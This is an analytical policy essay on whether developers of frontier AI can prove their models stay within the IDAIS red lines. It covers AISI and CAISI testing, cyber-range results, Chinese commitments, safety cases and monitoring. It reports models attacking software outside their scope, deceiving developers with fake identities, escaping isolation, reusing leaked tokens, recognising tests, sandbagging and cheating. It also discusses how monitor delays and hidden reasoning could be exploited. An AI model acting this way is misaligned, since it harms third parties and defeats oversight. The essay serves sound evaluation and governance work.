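In the IDAIS text, the Beijing signatories put the "onus" on developers of advanced AI to show "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the red lines. They wanted to reverse the usual practice for software, where companies can release most products without proving them harmless, and whoever thinks a product is dangerous must make the case.

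Experiments are nearly the only listed kind of proof that developers can so far offer for the most capable models. A quantitative guarantee would put an upper limit on the chance of a crossing, like the limit from 300 clean runs, and would depend on the same assumptions. Dong notes that mathematical proof works for some of the code that models write, and Concordia AI reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has a project on this, SafeWork-V1. But proving how a model will behave is much harder than proving that a program it wrote does what it should.

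The Beijing signatories left open whom the developer has to convince, a gap that IDAIS closed in Venice by naming national authorities.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

The first of the argument's three premises is that the developer knows most about the model. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, a collection that outside testers don't have.

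The developer knows the model, but a government may know more about the danger. Much of what experts know about weapons is secret, so a company could easily miss an answer that would help someone build a bomb. Developers therefore need the government's help to prove that a model doesn't cross the red line on weapons, even if they carry the burden of proof.

The second premise is that the harm may be irreversible. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *D* the loss from withholding it if it is safe. Release is better only when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, so *p* must be below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is 999 times *D*, *p* must be below 0.1 per cent.

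The third premise is that failing to find a danger does not show that there is none. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. The testers limited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that it reads and writes) per task, and the model reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When they removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt, so testing only with the limit would have understated what the model could do.

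Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and it runs a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2.2 per cent, which is still more than twenty times the 0.1 per cent limit above. To get below that limit, the test would have to catch more than 99 per cent of dangerous models. These figures are invented, but they show why passing a test may not be enough to justify a release.

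Together, the premises also provide an argument that making developers prove safety gives them an incentive to test carefully, because careless testing won't prove it. If critics have to prove danger instead, a developer that tests less carefully will find fewer problems and can release sooner.

The second premise is the weakest of the three when applied to all models, since most can't do anything catastrophic. The Venice signatories therefore asked for only limited testing of models below the early-warning thresholds.

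### Cost, delay and the missing standard

Running a test is now cheap. Even on AISI's hardest practice network, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November 2026, cost $168. The main expense is building good tests, and that network took AISI five months to build. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models.

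Safety testing costs matter more to small developers. At a 2024 forum in Shanghai hosted by Concordia AI (2024), Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, argued that third-party testers provide a public good that can lower the industry's safety costs. That is probably right, but a publicly funded tester also shifts part of the developer's burden to taxpayers.

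Delay is the more serious complaint, because a rival may release first and defenders may have to wait for a useful tool. Companies have responded by giving testers less time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have only five days. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, so five days may be enough to collect results, but it is hardly enough to read long records of what an agent did, notice something odd and design a new test for it. If the developer carries the burden of proof, a shortage of testing time should count against release, but at present the testers have to work around it.

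The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed standard. Participants in the Shanghai forum recognised that existing evaluation methods were insufficient and ad hoc, and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory said that understanding of the risks remained limited. Without a standard, a regulator could reject any evidence or accept a few good benchmark scores, depending on how strict it was.

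Dong adds a political version of this objection. American institutions write most of the standards for products that American firms build, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer or an institution carried out an assessment. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" also serve to protect certain companies and justify export controls. Dong still calls for rigorous evaluation before release, with tests that third parties can replicate, so that no one has to accept another country's word.

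The Oxford statement proposes that developers share predictions of how their systems will behave in third-party tests and after deployment, according to CHAI. This would help in the meantime, since a regulator could use the predictions without first settling how much risk is tolerable. A developer whose predictions keep failing has not shown that it understands its model, regardless of the model's test scores.

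Dangerous-capability tests can also do harm themselves, a risk the Beijing signatories did not mention. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

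In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them, and that in one it reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The agents had open internet access but no explicit rules on how to use it. These incidents suggest that a few well-secured test sites would be safer than requiring every developer to run such tests on its own premises. They don't justify releasing models untested, since an untested model has the same abilities.

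### The developer's tests and the institute's

When a developer tests its own model, it has full access and can act on the result at once, but it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's work on Astra's cyber abilities shows such testing at its best. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These findings are more believable because they go against OpenAI's commercial interest.

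OpenAI's results on Astra's behaviour were more comforting. The company reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks. But when AISI tested Astra in simulations before its public release, the model attacked software outside the scope of the exercise and completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

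These were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Astra created fake identities, used them to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

Both results can be correct, because a model can behave better on average and still behave worse in the rare situations that matter most. OpenAI drew on everyday coding work, where few tasks present an opportunity for an attack, whereas AISI built its simulations around earlier incidents. But Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's test, and someone who had read only OpenAI's comparison would have expected it to do better. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to judge whether the developer has met its burden of proof.

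An institute can provide a second opinion, but unless a law requires access and sets its terms, the developer decides whether to let the institute in, for how long, and which version of the model it can test.

### What the British and American institutes have tested

AISI has worked on models before release since its early days. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an announcement about the two institutes, reports that AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings. AISI's own list of publications also includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 that year. In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before their general release.

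The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. AP gives it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

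The terms give CAISI considerable access. Developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, experts from across government can take part, and tests can run in classified environments. This partly addresses the problem of secret weapons knowledge. However, NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release.

Outside testing can lead to real improvements. In 2025 CAISI's testers found a way to take over a ChatGPT Agent session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI's attempts to break safeguards have had a similar effect over a longer period. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the British technology ministry (DSIT), the time AISI's testers needed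 to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

It is much less clear that an institute's result has ever delayed a model. The best-documented cases of restraint had other causes. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) ties OpenAI's more cautious launch to the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (Punto Informatico) links the cancellation to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but neither article says that AISI's finding caused it.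 An institute's private warning could have delayed some other model without the public knowing.

The public also tends to learn the results after release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on the supply-chain attacks on 28 September. The gap for GPT-6.2 Astra was about two weeks.

Testing by the institutes in Britain and the United States therefore counts as *applied* for a series of named models, but continued access is only *promised*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not change this in November 2026, when he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Neither country has adopted the Beijing burden of proof through these arrangements, because a developer can release a model even if the institute has found a danger or has not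 finished testing.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's test of the model shows what such an evaluation can establish. The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

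Such challenges test individual skills that a real intruder would have to combine, so AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

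Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

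With only ten attempts, the true success rate could lie between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally capable versions would show a gap that large by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that capability can jump without a new product name. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer that updates its model has to meet the burden of proof again.

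The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

To close that gap, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with three administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The designers did not plant an attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models started without credentials on one machine and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research domain.

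AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
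| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The result has substantial caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, no human team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

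Even so, 12 successes out of 12 put the model's success rate on this range above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is far more than enough to establish the danger under a red line that allows no exceptions. Twelve failures would have shown only that the rate was probably below 22 per cent, a limit far too high to establish safety, so an experiment this small could not have shown that the model was safe.

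OpenAI defended the release by saying that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That may well be an adequate answer, but it is a different claim from the one AISI tested, and OpenAI would have to prove it too.

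### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, China's AI industry alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies. These are the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western voluntary promises. By the time a revised version appeared at the World AI Conference in July 2025, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined, bringing the total to 22. CAICT leads the initiative.

The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. In the English text of Commitment II, companies promise to have specialist teams test their models "prior to their release or update". The Chinese text explicitly requires red teaming at that point. Covering updates is a real strength, given how much the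 newer version of Mythos Preview differed from the one before.

The tests' content is further from the Beijing red lines. Under the commitment, companies are to focus their tests of large models on safety and reliability in general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention cyberattack, weapons, self-replication or deception, so a model that can break into a hospital's network might pass a test that a hospital chatbot would fail for giving wrong doses.

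Commitment VI comes closer. In the 2025 revision, companies also promised to assess the risk that people misuse AI in "frontier fields", though Concordia AI notes that the text does not define these risks. Under Commitment I, each company is to set its own "realistic" risk baselines. None of the seven commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails or to submit its results to anyone.

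A company can also satisfy the disclosure duty without publishing a test result. Commitment V covers a model's functions, limitations and possible risks, which a company may describe in a user agreement. The commitments' website summarizes 43 common practices, which CAICT began to collect in March 2025, but the summaries are generic and don't fill this gap. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on checking claims through tests. If those checks produce results for named models, outsiders could use them to assess the companies' promises.

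For now, Commitment II counts as *promised*. The companies promised to test models before release, but they did not accept that they must prove a model safe before releasing it.

### Published results for Chinese models

Outside institutes produced several of the public dangerous-capability results for Chinese models. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI also tested two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

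The shrinking gap between closed and open-weight models means that developers of open-weight models have more to prove before release. If a closed model crosses an early-warning threshold for cyberattack, an open-weight model of similar skill may follow within half a year, and its developer can't keep its safeguards in place once people have downloaded it.

However, a foreign institute's test does not meet the developer's burden of proof, because it usually comes too late and the developer has promised nothing about the outcome. Shanghai AI Laboratory's study of 18 models comes from inside China, but it is also third-party testing. To credit DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba or StepFun with Beijing-style proof, an outsider would need the company's own results for a named version, with the test conditions and the score at which the company would have stopped. General safety scores would not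 be enough. A company that publishes no such results may still run the tests and keep the results private for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers.

### Hard case: models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in tests. Dong gives the possibility that it will not as one reason checking AI will be harder than checking missiles.

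Models have many clues that they are being tested. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, its engineers put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a closed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is running it can probably also infer why they are running it.

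A model that detects signs of a test can deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging, but it can't perform above its ability. This makes failures less reliable evidence than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy show ability whether or not the model identified the network as a test, while a failure on the same range would have been open to doubt. Cheating is a separate problem, since a model that exploits a fault in the test can score well without the skill being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

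Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may act well when it suspects that someone is watching, or badly when it believes that nothing is at stake. AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its work on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If it also concluded that the targets were fake, the 29.2 per cent figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. After reading the records, AISI still thought such an attack was possible outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security.

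A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if models often recognise the test. In the invented example from earlier, passing a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models reduced the chance that a model was dangerous from 10 to 2.2 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent because models recognise it, a pass reduces the chance only to about 7.2 per cent, although the developer has done the same work.

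Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. In 2025 AISI's researchers built simulated coding tasks and asked four models from Anthropic and OpenAI to distinguish them from records of real use. The models did little better than chance. This is encouraging, though a model could also get that score by hiding that it recognized the simulations. The researchers could check for signs of this in the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models, but they did not have that access for GPT-5. How far anyone can trust a passed test therefore depends partly on the access testers are given.

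AISI's realistic simulations are also limited because the institute modelled them on past incidents. It describes finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an "urgent and open technical question". A developer can reasonably ask how to prove that its model lacks a failure nobody has imagined. On the Beijing signatories' view, that difficulty is a reason to withhold the model, or to release it only where people can watch it closely and withdraw it.

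## Safety cases and monitoring after release

The Venice signatories did not expect tests to find every failure, so they also asked developers for a "high-confidence safety case". IDAIS defines this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe, and calls it common practice in other safety-critical engineering.

Engineers in those fields share the signatories' view of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that someone must also thoroughly understand how it works inside. An engineer who knows why a valve cannot open at the wrong moment doesn't need three million trials to show it. Nobody understands a large language model that well, which makes the Venice demand hard to meet.

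The Venice definition is also stricter than the usual one, which does not require a safety case to include any numbers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found little clarity about what a safety case for an advanced model would look like, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate "nascent".

### A small safety case

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that runs on the company's servers inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. The company wants to show that the agent will not cross the Beijing red line on self-copying. All figures in this example are invented.

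| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the developer wants to show | The chance that the agent copies itself without approval is below 1 per cent a year |
| Conditions of use | Limit where the claim applies | The company's servers, 100 million sessions a year, sandbox and monitor switched on |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | A copy needs three things to happen: the agent tries, it gets out of the sandbox, and the monitor misses it |
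| Evidence | Supports each step | 3 million ordinary sessions with no attempt; 3,000 ordered escape attempts that all failed; 300 staged escapes that the monitor caught every time |
| Assumptions | State what the developer takes for granted | Future sessions resemble past ones; the sandbox and the monitor fail independently |

The rule that *n* clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/*n* puts the three rates at one in a million, one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The expected number of copies a year is then at most

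100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.001,

which is a chance of about 0.1 per cent, ten times better than the company claimed.

Suppose the second assumption is wrong because the agent's route out of the sandbox passes through the machine that stores the monitor's logs. An agent that escapes can then delete the record of its escape, so the monitor misses every real escape. The last factor rises from 1/100 to 1, and the chance of a copy within a year is about 9.5 per cent. The claim fails even though every test result in the table is still correct.

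The company can allow for this by stating how much it doubts the assumption. If *d* is the probability that the assumption is wrong, the overall risk is (1 − *d*) × 0.1 per cent + *d* × 9.5 per cent. This stays below 1 per cent only if *d* is below about 9.6 per cent, so the company has to be at least 90 per cent sure that the two barriers are independent. More staged escapes of the same kind would not make it surer, so someone has to inspect how the machines are connected.

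Strigini (2025) calls a figure like 9.5 per cent a "backup claim". For example, an engineer might claim an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ and add that, even if this is wrong, other facts support 10⁻⁴. Strigini thinks regulators are right to welcome the second claim, though it would be superfluous if the first were certain. Without a backup claim, a cautious regulator would have to assume the worst whenever the assumption fails, so a 1 per cent doubt would take the coding agent over its limit.

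Experience in aviation suggests that the assumptions in a safety case deserve most of the attention. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. When systems failed, the engineers had written the wrong requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, they had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing.

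The Venice signatories also wanted automated checks that the safety case's assumptions hold while a model is in use, and a safe shutdown if someone runs the model outside the conditions the case covers. In the example, a separate machine could check every few seconds that the monitor is receiving logs and stop the agent if it is not.

### Can anyone put a number on deception?

The first figure in the example is the least trustworthy. Nobody noticed an attempt in three million sessions, but some may have gone undetected, and a deceptive agent might wait for a better opportunity. Many researchers therefore object that a quantitative safety case requires numbers nobody can yet supply for deception or loss of control.

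*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers mostly measure isolated failures, which leaves it unclear how to combine the warning signs into one measure of risk. It divides loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, then splits these into 13 aspects that evaluators can test. This gives a safety case a better list of things to measure. But turning the scores into a probability would require a record of systems that permanently escaped control, and no such record exists.

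Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that developers tend to state the main claim as a yes or no, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". The evidence often cannot support such a definite statement. They favour asking how confident the developer is in the claim, which is useful to know even when confidence is low.

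A developer can also leave out the numbers and argue qualitatively. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' control;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
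- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

None of these has an assigned probability, but evidence could refute any of them. The second and third depend heavily on the fourth, because the absence of visible attempts is weak evidence if a model can hide its reasoning.

The simplest reply is to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails to copy itself even when testers order it to and help it, its intentions hardly matter. This argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic prepared for this in 2024 by sketching hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it is deliberately underperforming on tests. The argument has already stopped working for cyberattacks, since OpenAI could hardly claim that GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the skill after it succeeded 12 times on AISI's hardest range.

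The Beijing signatories had hoped for "quantitative guarantees" or mathematical proofs. The best-known programme for producing these, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a formal specification of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby call it an exception to the weak methods in company frameworks, but find that it covers only three of the eight steps that engineers of critical systems follow. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them, which they consider among the hardest and most failure-prone. For instance, a proof that an agent cannot send its weights over a network does not rule out the agent persuading an employee to carry them out on a disk.

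The objection therefore applies to motives but not to much of the rest of a safety case. Developers can count how often a sandbox holds or a monitor misses a staged attack, and an authority could reasonably insist on those numbers. For deception, a precise probability would be little more than a guess, so the authority would do better to ask for written reasons, a stated degree of doubt and a backup claim.

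### What "safe by design" adds

Concordia AI reports that the signatories in Shanghai asked for research into systems that are safe by design. Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-founder of the dialogues, uses the similar phrase "safety by design", which the ITU explains as building safeguards into a system from the start instead of patching it after deployment.

That can mean two things. One is to build safeguards around a model that nobody fully understands. Nuclear plant operators keep a reactor safe without a detailed picture of the core. They watch a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, and rely on protection systems that act when a value leaves the safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar safeguards for AI. They criticise company and national frameworks for relying on red teaming followed by adjustments to the same model, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

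In the example, the company could store the agent's weights on machines that the agent's network cannot reach. The safety case would then depend less on the agent's goals and more on wiring that engineers understand. But a guard works only if someone can define the safe range. That is feasible for self-copying but much harder for the red line on power seeking, because nobody has settled what "unduly" means.

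The other meaning is a model built so that it cannot behave dangerously. Bloomfield and Rushby say very high confidence requires knowledge of a system's inner workings. Developers of such a model would have that knowledge, and could base a safety case on how the model works instead of on testers' failure to find dangerous behaviour. No one knows how to build a model like this that is as capable as today's best, which is presumably why the signatories asked for research.

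### Published cases, and who had to approve them

If safety cases need approval from independent experts, as Venice suggests, uptake is thin.

AISI has studied safety cases since 2024, and its researchers have helped write templates for them, including one based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks. These are research examples that were not tied to any release decision, so they did not need approval. Google DeepMind researchers came closer to an actual safety case in 2025. They tested whether models could understand their own situation and evade oversight, found no worrying ability to do either, and presented the tests as part of a case that such models could not cause severe harm by scheming. This was also research, not a submission to an authority.

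Anthropic published a report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the work people give them, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The research organisation METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, the main model covered in the report, that May, so METR's review came after the decision to release it. Risk reports are now a regular part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

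OpenAI has described the most detailed procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

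*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI prepares to pause every affected run.

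Much of this resembles what the Venice signatories asked for. They wanted safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to cover incentives and accountability, and OpenAI makes the leader in charge of a run answer for its safety case in performance reviews. Pausing a run when an assumption fails serves the same purpose as the run-time check, but people do it, and more slowly. The approval process differs from the signatories' proposal because everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case, but do not require their consent for a run to proceed.

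thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give the board and technical staff a veto as well, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. The blogger also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The point about attempts matters for the arithmetic. A company that records only successful escapes throws away most of the evidence about how often its models try.

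By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. Later that month, thezvi quoted OpenAI's description of its four outside assessors, whose work is "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, plans to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate and publish its findings, a weaker role than the power of approval proposed at the Venice dialogue.

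OpenAI's commitment counts as *promised*, and would count as *applied* once outsiders could see a safety case for an identifiable model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something similar for the whole industry, with companies proving that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. This is close to the Venice scheme of thresholds and safety cases, but OpenAI leaves open who would enforce it and what part governments would play.

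In China, neither Shanghai AI Laboratory's 18 evaluations nor the voluntary commitments include a safety case.

### Danger before release

The Venice signatories tied the safety case to deployment, but two incidents in 2026 show that a model can do harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get around its isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

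The Venice text asks developers to show that systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross a red line, and experts could have to approve a safety case before further training. Company policies have also moved toward covering models before deployment, though unevenly. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one needs them earlier as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's policy for meeting Californian and European rules, covers models in external use but only some cases of internal use. The September guidelines, by contrast, apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

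For models in training or internal use, much of the safety case depends on monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

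An agent could therefore have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, so almost all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to pause. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on AISI's hardest range, but an hour is more than enough time to copy a file. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, which shortens the delay in that case.

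A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model writing it down accurately. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to conceal it without changing its behaviour.

### Watching a model in use

Evaluators test a model in a limited number of situations, and customers use it in many others. The Venice signatories were particularly concerned that advanced systems' interactions with one another and with users could create dangers that no test of a single system would reveal. They suggested continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where organisations have built AI into critical systems.

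The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard the first of these is. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, acknowledged that there were no good methods for overseeing many agents working together. The researchers also knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, whereas a monitor has to detect one among millions of ordinary sessions without that information.

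A developer can rely less on the monitor by releasing a model in stages. Dong recounts that Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected institutions and opened it to the public only after adding safeguards. Each stage provides evidence for the next, but only if the developer is prepared to stop or go back.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor or replace their copies, which removes most of the safety case for the coding agent. If users ran the open version without a sandbox or monitor, only the first factor would remain, and 100 million sessions could include up to 100 attempts with nothing to block them. Even the first factor is unreliable, because users can retrain the model to attempt what the original would not.

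A safety case for an open-weight model has to rest almost entirely on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. It must also hold for whatever users could add later, including further training and better tools. The developer can't plan to correct a mistaken assumption after release, so the case needs a larger safety margin from the start.

Companies that host open models for others can still watch for misuse on their own servers, and an incident database can collect reports from anyone. An authority could learn of problems this way, but it could not stop someone from running a private copy. Open weights also have an advantage, since independent researchers can examine the model itself and rerun the developer's tests without asking permission. The best time for that scrutiny is before publication, when an authority could give outside experts the weights under controlled conditions and the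 developer could still decide not to release the model.

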